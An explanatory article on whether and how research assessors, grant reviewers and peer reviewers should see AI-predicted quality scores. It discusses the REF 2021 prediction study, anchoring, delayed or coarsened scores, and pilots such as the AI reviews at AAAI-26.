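Thelwall and colleagues considered four ways of using the predictions in a live exercise. In the first three, the AI score replaces the human one for some articles:

- In Strategy 1, assessors in the most predictable subjects would grade about 69% of the journal articles, and the system would grade the rest. This would have saved 12,639 reviews in REF 2021, but could have changed a small submission's overall result by up to 8%.
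- In Strategy 2, the panel would accept only the predictions that the system was most confident about, and assessors would review the others. This brings the saving down to the 2,879 easy articles.
- In Strategy 3, assessors would grade a tenth of the articles, then another tenth that the system found hard, and so on for up to nine rounds, until it could predict the remainder with 85% accuracy. The saving would have been 3,688 articles.

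None of these creates much risk of anchoring, because nobody has to grade a paper while seeing its AI score. But the system's errors go directly into the results.

Under Strategy 4, humans would still decide the grade for every output, with the AI score as support. Each sub-panel would choose whether to receive predictions. Once its assessors had reliably graded at least half of the articles, the system would be trained on those grades and predict the rest, except for articles from the two most recent years, which have had too little time to collect citations. The panel would see each predicted grade with the estimated probability that it was right, and the system's overall accuracy in that subject. For interdisciplinary work, it could also see predictions from models trained on other panels' grades.

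The sub-panel would then decide how to use this information. Thelwall and colleagues describe three main options. The AI score could inform or cross-check the assessors' grades, as citation data already did in some subjects. It could replace the third reviewer, or the second where there are only two, and the remaining assessors could overrule it. Or the panel could use it only at the end, to "mop up" cases that assessors had failed to settle.

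Under Strategy 4, a panel could carry on if the system failed, but the strategy would save almost no time because people would still read nearly everything. Thelwall and colleagues expected it to make scores more accurate, but they did not test this. Their experiments compared predictions with grades that panels had already given, and no assessor saw a prediction while grading. The expected improvement depends on assessors using good predictions and resisting bad ones, which experts in other fields have done only partly.

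### The three conditions

The researchers presented their results at focus groups and other meetings, mainly in May and June 2022. Most focus-group members preferred some version of Strategy 4. One comment was that it would need rules limiting when assessors could view the predictions, so that they weren't influenced too much.

The final recommendations turn that remark into an access rule. Under Strategy 4, the system would hide all predictions from assessors until three things were true:

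1. The panel had evaluated at least 50% of the articles.
2. Assessors had compared and adjusted their scores enough for the scores to be close to their eventual accuracy.
3. The panel was near the end of the assessment period and dealing with the difficult cases that remained.

The first condition is partly a technical necessity, because the system needs grades from the current exercise. Older grades go out of date. The number of journal articles graded 4* rose by 60% between the 2014 and 2021 exercises, and the system was less accurate when the researchers trained it on one year's articles and applied it to another's. The 50% threshold also matches the share of articles they used for training in their main tests. Research on anchoring gives no reason to prefer 50% to 40% or 70%, but the condition guarantees that assessors grade at least half of the articles without seeing an AI score.

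A language model could score every article on the first day without waiting for these grades, so the only reason for the delay would be to protect assessors' judgement. The panel would still need some grades of its own to convert the model's ranking into grades, because an article in the model's top 10% could be a 4* in one subject and a 3* in another. A few hundred calibrated grades might be enough, which is well under half the total in a large subject.

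The second condition protects both the system and the assessors. If assessors avoid the extreme grades in the early months, a system trained on their grades will too, and will still predict 3* after the panel becomes more willing to give 1* and 4*. Assessors are also probably easier to influence while they are unsure of the panel's standard. If everyone on a panel saw AI scores at that stage, the scores could help to set the standard, and a calibration meeting would not reveal their influence.

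The third condition does the most to limit how many decisions the AI can influence. Suppose a sub-panel has 2,000 outputs and the system can predict a grade for all of them. Suppose the panel doesn't agree on a stable standard until its 1,200th output, and settles 1,800 without much trouble.

| When the panel sees AI scores | Outputs already graded | Decisions still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0 | 2,000 |
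| After the first condition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the first two | 1,200 | 800 |
| After all three | 1,800 | 200 |

These numbers are invented, and the last row is the least certain because the recommendation does not define "near the end". A panel running late might decide it had reached that point with 600 outputs left. The second condition is also hard to apply as written, since nobody knows the eventual accuracy until the panel has finished. A panel could check it roughly by regrading some early outputs and seeing whether the grades still changed.

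The table also applies only if the panel leaves its first 1,800 grades alone. Thelwall and colleagues suggested that panels might use the predictions as a final check for anomalies, which would expose those grades to the predictions too. If the AI disagreed with 30% of them, the panel would have 540 disagreements to review. The veterinary radiologists described earlier changed about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, and the prostate radiologists about 20%. At those rates, the panel would change between 27 and 110 settled grades. A final check could therefore change about as many grades as using the predictions in the 200 late decisions.

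Hiding the AI score would still leave assessors able to see some of the information behind it. Thelwall and colleagues wanted citation data to stay available throughout the assessment, in addition to the predictions. Citation measures were the system's most powerful inputs in the subjects where it was most accurate. An assessor could therefore give a heavily cited paper a 4* partly because of its citations, then find months later that the AI score was also 4*. She might take this as a second opinion, even though the AI score was based largely on the same evidence.

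### Objections from panel members

Some focus-group members thought the delay would be unfair, because a borderline paper that the panel settled in its second month would get no AI score, while a similar paper left until the tenth month would have one. The panel could avoid this by postponing every borderline decision until the AI scores arrived, but one panel chair said this would create significant extra work. Assessors would have to return to papers they had read months before and remember or work out again why they had been unsure.

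Panels already give difficult outputs a third reader or send them to another panel for advice, so using extra evidence on hard cases is not unfair unless some universities' work is more likely to be graded late. Some sub-panels in 2021 assessed articles in random order to reduce bias towards institutions, but members of others may have graded a university's outputs together. There, most of a small university's papers could be graded before the AI scores appeared, or most of them after. It would then matter which universities the AI's errors favoured. When Thelwall and colleagues replaced human grades with predictions at 65–72% accuracy, the results shifted moderately in favour of smaller and lower-scoring submissions.

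Many outputs would never have an AI score. The system covered only journal articles, and the figures for Strategy 1 imply that about 63% of those were old enough for it to score. If 82% of outputs are journal articles, it could score only about half of a typical panel's outputs (0.82 × 0.63 = 0.52). The panel would therefore have to settle perhaps 100 of the 200 late cases in the example without an AI score.

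Focus-group members also worried about differences between subjects. Some thought every sub-panel should follow the same process so that none felt singled out, but more were content to let each sub-panel choose, as sub-panels already did with citation data.

The other main complaint was about time. Panel members spend most of a summer on the REF and want all their reading allocated at the start, so panel chairs disliked the repeated rounds in Strategies 2 and 3 most. Strategy 4 avoids those rounds, but one participant still thought its extra administration outweighed its value. Under the recommendations, the funding bodies would build the system into the REF's software at least a year in advance to limit the disruption.

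Participants also feared that universities would chase highly ranked journals, citations and large author teams if they knew that these raised a predicted grade. The REF tells assessors not to judge an article by its journal, and some participants thought that an AI system using journal data would undermine this instruction. Releasing the scores late reduces the number of grades that such data can affect, but universities might still change their behaviour to raise the scores.

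*Before we automate REF there are three issues*, an article on the higher education policy site Wonkhe, warns that if AI leads panel members to read less deeply, fewer people in the 2030s and 2040s may have the expertise to check its assessments. The three conditions would help prevent this, because assessors would have to read and grade most outputs before seeing any AI scores.

### The cases left until the end

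The third condition reveals AI scores for the outputs that the panel has found hardest, which are probably also the cases where a visible score has the most influence. No study has tested this on a REF panel, so it is an inference from experiments on other tasks. In those experiments, people who felt they knew less about a subject showed more anchoring, and workers checking figures missed most of the errors that were hard to verify. A panel divided between 3* and 4* has good arguments for both grades, so almost any AI score will match some member's view.

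The predictions are probably also least accurate for the outputs that the panel finds difficult. The system was most accurate on articles that looked typical of their grade, and the panel would already have settled most of those. Its 65–72% accuracy comes from tests in which the researchers chose at random which articles it learned from and which it predicted. Under the three conditions, it would instead learn from the 1,800 outputs that the panel had found manageable and predict scores for the 200 difficult ones, which may have few close equivalents among the 1,800.

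As another invented example, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 decisions still exposed after the first condition are ordinary and 200 are difficult. The AI is wrong on a quarter of the ordinary ones and half of the difficult ones, which makes it 70% accurate overall. A wrong AI score leads the panel to abandon a correct grade in one in five ordinary cases and two in five difficult ones.

ordinary cases: 800 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 40 grades spoiled

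difficult cases: 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40 grades spoiled

Wrong AI scores would spoil 80 grades under the first condition alone and 40 under all three. The stricter rule would cut the number of decisions exposed to AI scores by four fifths but the number of spoiled grades by only half, because the decisions it leaves exposed are the vulnerable ones. That is still a large improvement, and the panel would also benefit from any grades that correct AI scores put right.

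The late cases might go better than this. By then at least two people have read the paper and can say why they disagree, so the panel has far more to weigh against an AI score than an assessor has on first opening the file. The panel would also see the estimated probability that each prediction was right, which should often be low for hard cases. A sensible panel would give little weight to a prediction marked "3*, 45% likely". The panel still has to settle the disagreement somehow, and a weak prediction may be no worse as a tie-breaker than citation counts or deferring to whichever assessor holds out longer.

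The panel could also ask assessors to record their own judgement on each of the 200 remaining cases before they see its AI score. The three conditions do not require this, but it would take only a minute or two per case.

### A recommendation to test, not to adopt

Thelwall and colleagues did not recommend adopting the access rule. They considered Strategy 4 the best of the four, but thought its small advantages did not justify the extra administration or the incentives it would give universities. Their main recommendation, Strategy 5, was to use the predictions only for pilot testing in the next REF. The three conditions were advice for funding bodies that wanted to go further.

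A pilot would need a human benchmark. A companion list of recommendations on the University of Wolverhampton's *Can Journal Article Quality be Assessed by AI?* (2022) suggests that the next REF should record how often reviewers agree before they see and discuss each other's scores. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether 70% accuracy is poor or close to the best possible in a subject where experts often disagree. The list also recommends warning panel members about possible bias in citation data and AI scores, but the experiments on warnings give little reason to rely on this.

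### UK policy since 2022

Research England, one of the four funding bodies, commissioned *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025) from a team led by Richard Watermeyer at the University of Bristol. According to the university's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*, the team studied 16 universities and found that some were already using generative AI, without waiting for a pilot, to review and score their own research before deciding what to submit. Watermeyer described this use as widespread but quiet, and said that many people expected REF panel members to use AI as well.

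The team also surveyed nearly 400 academics and professional staff. According to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025), two thirds strongly disagreed with universities using AI to support internal assessment of outputs, and three quarters with REF panels using it to assess them. Opposition was strongest in the arts, humanities and social sciences and among people who did not use the tools. The 2022 system's predictions had been least accurate in the arts and humanities, so some sceptics had good reason to expect little from AI.

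The REF-AI team called for national guidance and a governance framework for AI in the REF. HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF* pointed out that the REF had no equivalent at the time to the guidance research funders had issued for grants. According to *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment*, by the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the REF's director, Rebecca Fairbairn, had said that UKRI's grants policy would inform a policy for REF 2029. Some universities wrote their own rules. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows generative AI for modelling submissions and editing drafts, but not for any decision about research quality or selection.

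The final guidance and panel criteria for REF 2029 appeared on 11 November 2026. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), a summary by the consultancy Research Consulting, describes a cautious approach that allows AI in the assessment process only for internal administration and leaves judgements of quality to people. This access rule is simpler than the one proposed in 2022, because panels would get no official AI scores. It removes the risk of anchoring on such scores, but also the chance to learn how assessors would respond to them. It does not by itself stop an assessor from privately asking a chatbot for a grade. The medical, life and physical sciences will still use citation data, in differing ways, and so will one social science sub-panel, but the arts and humanities will not.

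Three weeks later, Catriona Firth of Research England said that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI, given how much money depends on it. Discussing the exercise after 2029, Firth said the funding bodies would not adopt anything radically different until they had tested it. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) also reports Firth's view that winning social acceptance for AI tools would be a large challenge. The money at stake is a good reason not to show untested AI scores to panels whose grades count, but a much weaker reason not to run a pilot that calculates predictions out of the panels' sight, since these could not change anyone's funding. Only a real exercise produces expert grades for well over 100,000 articles, so a funding body would find it hard to get as much evidence for the 2030s anywhere else.

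Grant funders have different rules, which cover grant applications and not the REF. In June 2026 a group that includes UKRI, Cancer Research UK and the Royal Society revised its common position on generative AI, set out in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*. Reviewers must not put confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders do not use such tools to make funding decisions, but they may use secure versions to process applications. The rules do not directly address whether a reviewer may see a score that the funder's own software has produced, so a funder could show reviewers that score and still truthfully say that people made the decision.

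UKRI has since listed exploring the safe use of AI-assisted assessment among eight changes to grant assessment that it began introducing in October 2026. It will start with a retrospective trial, in which it and the UK Metascience Unit will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made at the time. As in the Wolverhampton study, those people did not see the AI's assessments, so the trial will measure agreement unaffected by anchoring. Where the two differ, the trial cannot show which was right without further evidence, such as how the funded projects turned out. It also cannot show what reviewers would have decided if they had seen the AI's assessments. To find that out, UKRI would have to show AI scores to some reviewers and withhold them from others.

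## Showing assessors less than the full score

Delaying AI scores protects only the judgements assessors make before the scores appear. An organisation could also change what assessors see by removing the number, shuffling a ranking, replacing an exact mark with a broad band, or showing the evidence the AI found without its verdict.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have worked on a similar problem for years. A DNA sample from a crime scene may mix material from several people or be too degraded to give a full profile. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may then read an ambiguous result as a match. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that a case manager should hold the case information and release it to the analyst in stages:

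1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. She records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely the test is to have missed something. She also lists the variants that would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
2. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim, and works out what the unknown person contributed.
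3. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit that description are in the population.
4. The analyst sees the suspect's profile and checks it against what she has already written.

By the last step, the examiner can't adjust her criteria to fit the suspect without leaving a trace. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that a later version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits how far examiners may change their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material. The judgement-first workflow doesn't limit such changes.

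Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the approach to expert decisions in general. Experts should never see irrelevant information. They should start with the evidence itself, then receive other relevant information in an order that depends on three properties. *Operation makalu air crash* illustrates these with the identification of bodies from dental records:

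- Less biasing information comes before more biasing information. Telling an examiner that the missing person had a gap between the front teeth could influence what she sees in the body's mouth.
- More objective information comes before less objective information, so a photograph of the teeth comes before someone's chart of them.
- Essential information comes before marginal information, so the materials used in fillings come before a history of gum disease.

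A research assessor would read the paper first. An AI score is relevant but strongly biasing, so they would see it last, and only if they needed it.

The original proposal had little evidence behind it. In a published comment, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so nobody could tell whether the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that such effects had appeared in other forensic fields and that most sciences already use blind procedures. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, then checked the studies they cited and found that several had tested only students. Two studies of working fingerprint experts gave some support but had only five and six participants.

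### Rankings and match scores

A larger fingerprint study looked at bias from a machine. Police use Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS) to search millions of stored prints for ones that resemble a mark from a crime scene. The system returns a ranked list of candidates with match scores, and a human examiner decides whether any of them matches the mark.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, altered these lists and sent them to 23 qualified examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners did not know they were in a study. The first of three experiments used 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. The researchers put the true match at the top of the list for some examiners, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom for others, and left it out for most.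 Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons. The other two experiments altered the match scores, either alone or together with the ranking.

The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. When they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even if the true match was further down. Changing the match scores did not affect their decisions.

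Position may matter more than the score because it shapes how the examiner works. She reaches the fifteenth print after rejecting 14 others, when she may be tired and expect another failure. She can also ignore a number more easily than the order of her work. Giving the top candidates more attention is partly sensible in ordinary casework, where the ranking is informative. But the examiners had to reach a conclusion on every print, and a human check is most valuable when the machine ranks a true match low.

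Some examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the lists. The experiment supports shuffling much more strongly than removing the scores. Shuffling also matters when an organisation hides AI marks but sorts its assessors' papers from the highest predicted mark to the lowest. The assessors would soon notice the pattern, and the order could affect them even if they did not.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 online participants to compare a picture of a robber with three men whom facial recognition software had supposedly found. All three were lookalikes and presumably innocent. The researchers randomly distributed the software's supposed confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 among the three men.

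Participants rated the man with the 98 as most similar to the robber (4.21 out of 7), followed by the man with the 90 (3.58) and the man with the 84 (3.20). However, the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third picked each man.

Even the effect on similarity ratings may not come from the scores. The first face always had the 98, the second the 90 and the third the 84, so participants may have given higher ratings to faces they saw earlier. Most participants also did badly on an attention check, and their inattention could have hidden a real effect on identifications.

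In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23% the man who had served in the military. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may bias people more than a number does. They also point out that the first task used White faces and the second used Black ones, and that most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to recognise, and difficult judgements are more easily biased.

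### A verdict with or without reasons

If words influence people more than numbers, adding an explanation to an AI score could make assessors over-rely on it more. Many designers expect explanations to reduce over-reliance, because they give assessors something to check.

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, compared the two in a real competition. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, screens out about half of its applications before sending the rest to judges. In the study, 72 people connected with MIT Solve and 156 students screened 48 applications on global health. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4 on each criterion, and the same verdicts with a written rationale.

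Three of the five criteria were objective, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two were subjective, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth a judge's time. The researchers' estimates imply these pass rates:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
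| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Verdicts shown without a rationale already had a large effect. Adding the rationale raised compliance further only when GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion, lowering the pass rate by another 11.5 percentage points. Screeners connected with MIT Solve responded much like the students.

Screeners can check whether a prototype exists by looking for it in the application, but they have no similar test for whether an idea is good enough, so they can end up deciding on the strength of a fluent rationale. They also had only two and a half minutes per application, which left little time to question the rationale. People with more time might resist it better.

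In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, Lane and colleagues report that screeners chose better applications with either kind of AI help than without it. Adding the rationale increased compliance but did not improve their choices compared with showing the verdict alone. There were also signs that it led screeners to reject more ideas that were promising but unconventional. Judging research is mostly subjective in this sense, so a panel that shows AI scores may do better without the accompanying argument.

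### Evidence without a verdict

The opposite approach is to show assessors the evidence without the verdict. Researchers have studied this with people who check AI answers, because AI companies use such checks to train and test their models.

In their study of freelancers checking GPT-4's answers, Recchia and colleagues tried to help half the participants by giving them six research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. This group got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

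The questions made people less inclined to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong. One reason is that many of the questions were poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the truth.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an older model, and half of them also saw its arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone scored 75%, which was significantly better than the group without the arguments but not the group with them. This is weak evidence that balanced arguments help, because the researchers compared each group with the model but didn't compare the two groups with each other.

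Participants in the main experiment had already seen GPT-4's answer, so it did not test the research questions without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested showing people evidence alone. Participants checked the factual accuracy of AI-written text with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and the evidence it had found, their trust matched its reliability better.

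This is the most direct support for removing the verdict, but the method suits fact-checking unusually well. A good source can show that a date is wrong, whereas no search result can show that a paper deserves a 3* instead of a 4*. An AI could still find earlier papers with similar results, or point to the page where the sample size changes, and leave the assessor to decide how much these matter. But she would depend on what the AI retrieved, so she could make an omission error if it missed the most important earlier paper.

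### Coarser scores

An organisation can also show assessors a less precise version of the AI's verdict. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) explains how this could improve decisions even though it removes information.

Suppose a lender should approve every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. A loan officer who trusts her own impression too much might reject someone to whom the AI gives a 60% chance. If she sees only that the AI's figure is above 50%, she cannot tell this applicant from one at 95%, so she is more likely to approve. But she may also reject an applicant at 95% whom she would have approved if she had seen the number.

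Coarsening can also correct over-reliance. Suppose the officer knows something worrying about an applicant and should approve only if the AI's figure is at least 70%, but she trusts the AI so much that she would approve at 55%. If she is told only that the figure is below 70%, she has to allow for the chance that it is much lower, and she refuses. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, a yes-or-no message can completely correct this kind of over-reliance if its designer knows the officer's own view of each applicant and sets the threshold accordingly.

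Designers rarely know that. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good approximation is usually the threshold that someone with only the AI's figure would use:

threshold = loss from a bad loan / (loss from a bad loan + gain from a good loan)

The threshold is 50% if a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, and 75% if it loses three times as much.

In one experiment, 149 American loan specialists decided on real past applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. They were right 74% of the time when they saw only whether the AI's score was above 50%, 70% when they saw the exact score, and 68% without AI. Accuracy was 69% with a threshold of 30% and 67% with a threshold of 70%, so a badly chosen threshold removed the benefit. The 50% threshold's advantage over the exact score fell from four points to three after the researchers accounted for differences between the applications,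 but it remained statistically significant. The 50% threshold also saved about three seconds per application.

This improvement came from the specialists following the AI more when they saw the simpler message, not from less over-reliance. They had been giving their own impressions too much weight. Following the AI more was bound to help on average, because it had all the information they had and would have been right 82% of the time by itself. An assessor who has read a paper closely may have information that the AI lacks, and following the AI more could then do harm. The benefit also may not carry over to other tasks, since another experiment, with online fact-checkers, found coarser predictions no better than full ones.

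The yes-or-no message also suited a yes-or-no decision. For a mark out of 100, the loss of information depends on the width of the bands. If AI scores are spread evenly within each band and an assessor treats the middle of the band as the prediction, its typical error is approximately:

error = √(AI's typical error² + band width² / 12)

If an AI's scores are typically off by 10 points, showing 20-point bands instead raises the error only to 11.5 points, but showing two 50-point bands raises it to 17.6. Moderately broad bands therefore lose little accuracy, and they might also weaken the anchor. An assessor who finds any mark from 55 to 72 defensible might settle on 72 after seeing a score of 80, but a band of 60 to 80 includes most of the marks she would consider.

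Bands also exaggerate small differences at their edges. With an edge at 80, scores of 79 and 81 would look further apart than they are. The red flags had this effect on the veterinary radiologists. For a REF panel, the worst place for a band edge would be the boundary between 3* and 4*.

### Working out the hidden score

These rules all do little if assessors can infer the information they aren't shown. The loan specialists did this to some extent, approving more applicants after a "yes" when the threshold was higher. This was reasonable, because a figure above 70% is a better sign than a figure above 30%.

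Some rules for limiting access still reveal almost all of the AI's assessment. Suppose an assessor recommends accepting a paper, and the software shows a flag only when the AI's recommendation differs from hers. If the only options are accept and reject, she can work out the AI's recommendation whether or not a flag appears. With four grades she learns less, but a flag after she gives the top grade still means that the AI's grade is lower.

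The effect of showing assessors only the AI's written comments is harder to judge. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI used AI-written reviews without ratings in 2026, and a funder could do the same with grant applications. But if a review calls the contribution incremental and lists five weaknesses and one strength, most readers will guess that the AI's rating was low. Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed GPT-4's rationales more when they were persuasive and when its judgements on different criteria were consistent. A review would keep most of that persuasiveness and consistency if the funder deleted the verdict.

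An organisation could measure the leak before using such comments. It would show the text, without the papers, to people who had not seen the AI's marks and ask them to guess each one. If r is the correlation between their guesses and the real marks, the uncertainty that remains is approximately:

remaining uncertainty = spread of the AI's marks × √(1 − r²)

If the AI's marks have a standard deviation of 12 points and the correlation is 0.8, the remaining uncertainty is 7.2 points. Deleting the mark would then hide about as much as replacing it with a 25-point band. At a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty would be only 3.7 points, so deleting the mark would be little different from showing it.

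If the AI's comments reveal much about its score, the organisation could remove evaluative words, turn criticisms into questions, or have the AI list the same number of strengths and weaknesses for every paper. These changes have drawbacks too. Listing equal numbers could make a fatal flaw look like one of three minor complaints, and an assessor needs to know about a fatal flaw even if mentioning it reveals the AI's opinion.

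## Restricting which people see the score

An organisation can also leave the AI score unchanged and limit who sees it. A journal might show it to the editor but not to the reviewers. The main reason is that averaging several marks, as in the earlier panel example, cannot cancel an error that all the assessors took from the same AI score.

### Why independent marks are worth protecting

Suppose two assessors mark the same paper and the organisation averages their marks. If they are equally accurate, and their errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ:

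error variance of the average = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If two assessors' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average mark is 0.5σ². If seeing the same AI score raises ρ to 0.6, the variance rises to 0.8σ². For assessors who are each typically 10 points from the right mark, the typical error of the average rises from 7.1 points to 8.9. Together, the two are then only as accurate as 1.25 independent assessors.

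Adding more assessors helps little. If the correlation between any two assessors is ρ, the variance of the average of n assessors is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a hundred assessors could not reduce the variance below 0.6σ².

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. It arises when each assessor gives the AI score a weight of 0.55, assuming the AI is as accurate as the assessors and all the errors start out unrelated. That weight is close to the average of 0.51 among the pathologists described earlier.

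But the formula assumes that each assessor is as accurate with the AI score as without it, and a good score can make her more accurate. The next table, which allows for this, compares two assessors working without AI, two who both see the AI score and give it half the weight, and two who never see it but whose marks the organisation averages with the AI's.

| AI's typical error | No AI | Both assessors see the score | Neither sees it, average of three |
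|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points (worse than the assessors) | 7.1 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 points (equal) | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 points (better) | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

When the AI is as accurate as the assessors, keeping its score separate is only slightly better than showing it to both of them. Showing the score works better if the AI is more accurate than they are, although the organisation could make up the difference by keeping the score separate and giving it more weight in the average. More importantly, keeping the score separate lets the organisation choose that weight and change it after finding out how accurate the AI is.

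Independent marks also reveal mistakes. Suppose the organisation sends a paper to a third reader whenever two marks differ by more than 15 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, two independent assessors differ by that much on about 29% of papers. If both move their marks halfway to the same AI score, that falls to about 3%. The panel would look far more consistent, but most of the extra agreement would come from the shared AI score, and most of the papers that independent marking would have flagged would no longer go to a third reader.

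Assessors also share some errors of their own, so an AI score costs somewhat less independence in practice than these figures suggest.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI conference divided access by seniority in reviewing papers for its 2026 meeting. It had received more than 30,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

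OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no rating or recommendation.

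Under AAAI's instructions to reviewers, area chairs and senior committee members, who recommend which papers to accept, could read the AI review as soon as it was generated. If a paper failed the first phase, ordinary reviewers saw the AI review when the decision came out. If it passed, they saw the AI review only after all the human reviewers had submitted their reviews and ratings, shortly before the authors responded. They could then revise their own reviews and ratings. At the end, an AI-written summary of the reviewers' discussion went only to the senior members and area chairs.

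For ordinary reviewers, this was a judgement-first workflow with a delay of several weeks, so their first ratings were independent of the AI review. The senior members, however, read the AI review together with two human reviews before recommending whether a paper should go on to the second phase. The AI could therefore influence which papers advanced without affecting any reviewer's rating.

The organisers evaluated the pilot mainly with a voluntary survey, which drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and were more likely to overemphasise minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

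A separate test pointed the same way. Biswas and colleagues used AI to plant 783 errors in copies of published papers. The review system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single instruction. It caught 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of those affecting significance. (Two people who inspected 35 of the planted errors agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review.)

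Nobody tested whether the AI reviews influenced human ratings. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. These answers are weak evidence, because people often don't notice anchoring. They also provide little information about the senior members and area chairs, who gave only 129 of the committee's 1,434 responses about AI reviews.

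Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. The conference could compare reviewers' ratings before and after they saw the AI review, but reviewers saw the other human reviews at the same time and the authors' replies soon afterwards, and any of these could have changed their minds. A follow-up at the language-technology conference EMNLP, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), compares the usefulness and accuracy of AI reviews rather than their effect on reviewers' ratings.

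### Reviewers who consult their own AI

Withholding an official AI review protects independence only if reviewers don't get one elsewhere. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised experiment at the machine learning conference ICML. Some reviewers had to work without language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the papers. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy.

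Despite this large difference in use, average paper scores were almost identical, at 3.31 under one policy and 3.32 under the other. This suggests that marks didn't become harsher or softer overall. It doesn't show that reviewers stayed independent, because the averages could match whether reviewers' errors were unrelated or all came from the same model. The permissive policy also prohibited asking a model for its verdict, but 36.5% of reviewers under it reported at least one prohibited use.

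*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) adds to the concern because it finds that AI reviews resemble one another. It examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that each had at least one human and one AI review. In randomly chosen pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, average human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, AI scores 71%, and the two together 88%.

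The combined result fits the idea that AI scores add something when people also judge the paper separately, but averaging more reviews reduces noise whoever wrote them. The decision-makers had also read these reviews, so the figures partly measure each review's influence rather than its accuracy.

### A machine that scores separately

Some essay tests have kept human and machine scores apart for years. On the GRE, a graduate admissions test, the testing organisation ETS has had a trained rater and a computer program called e-rater score each essay separately. ETS averages the two scores if they are close; otherwise, it brings in a second human rater and drops the program's score.

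ETS can use the gap between the two scores to decide which essays a second person should read. Suppose the first rater makes a serious error on 50 of 1,000 essays and the program on 100, and their errors are unrelated. The program will correctly score about 45 of the 50 essays the rater got wrong, and those essays will show a gap. About 95 essays that only the program got wrong will also show one. The second person therefore reads about 140 essays instead of 1,000 and has the chance to correct nine tenths of the first rater's serious errors.

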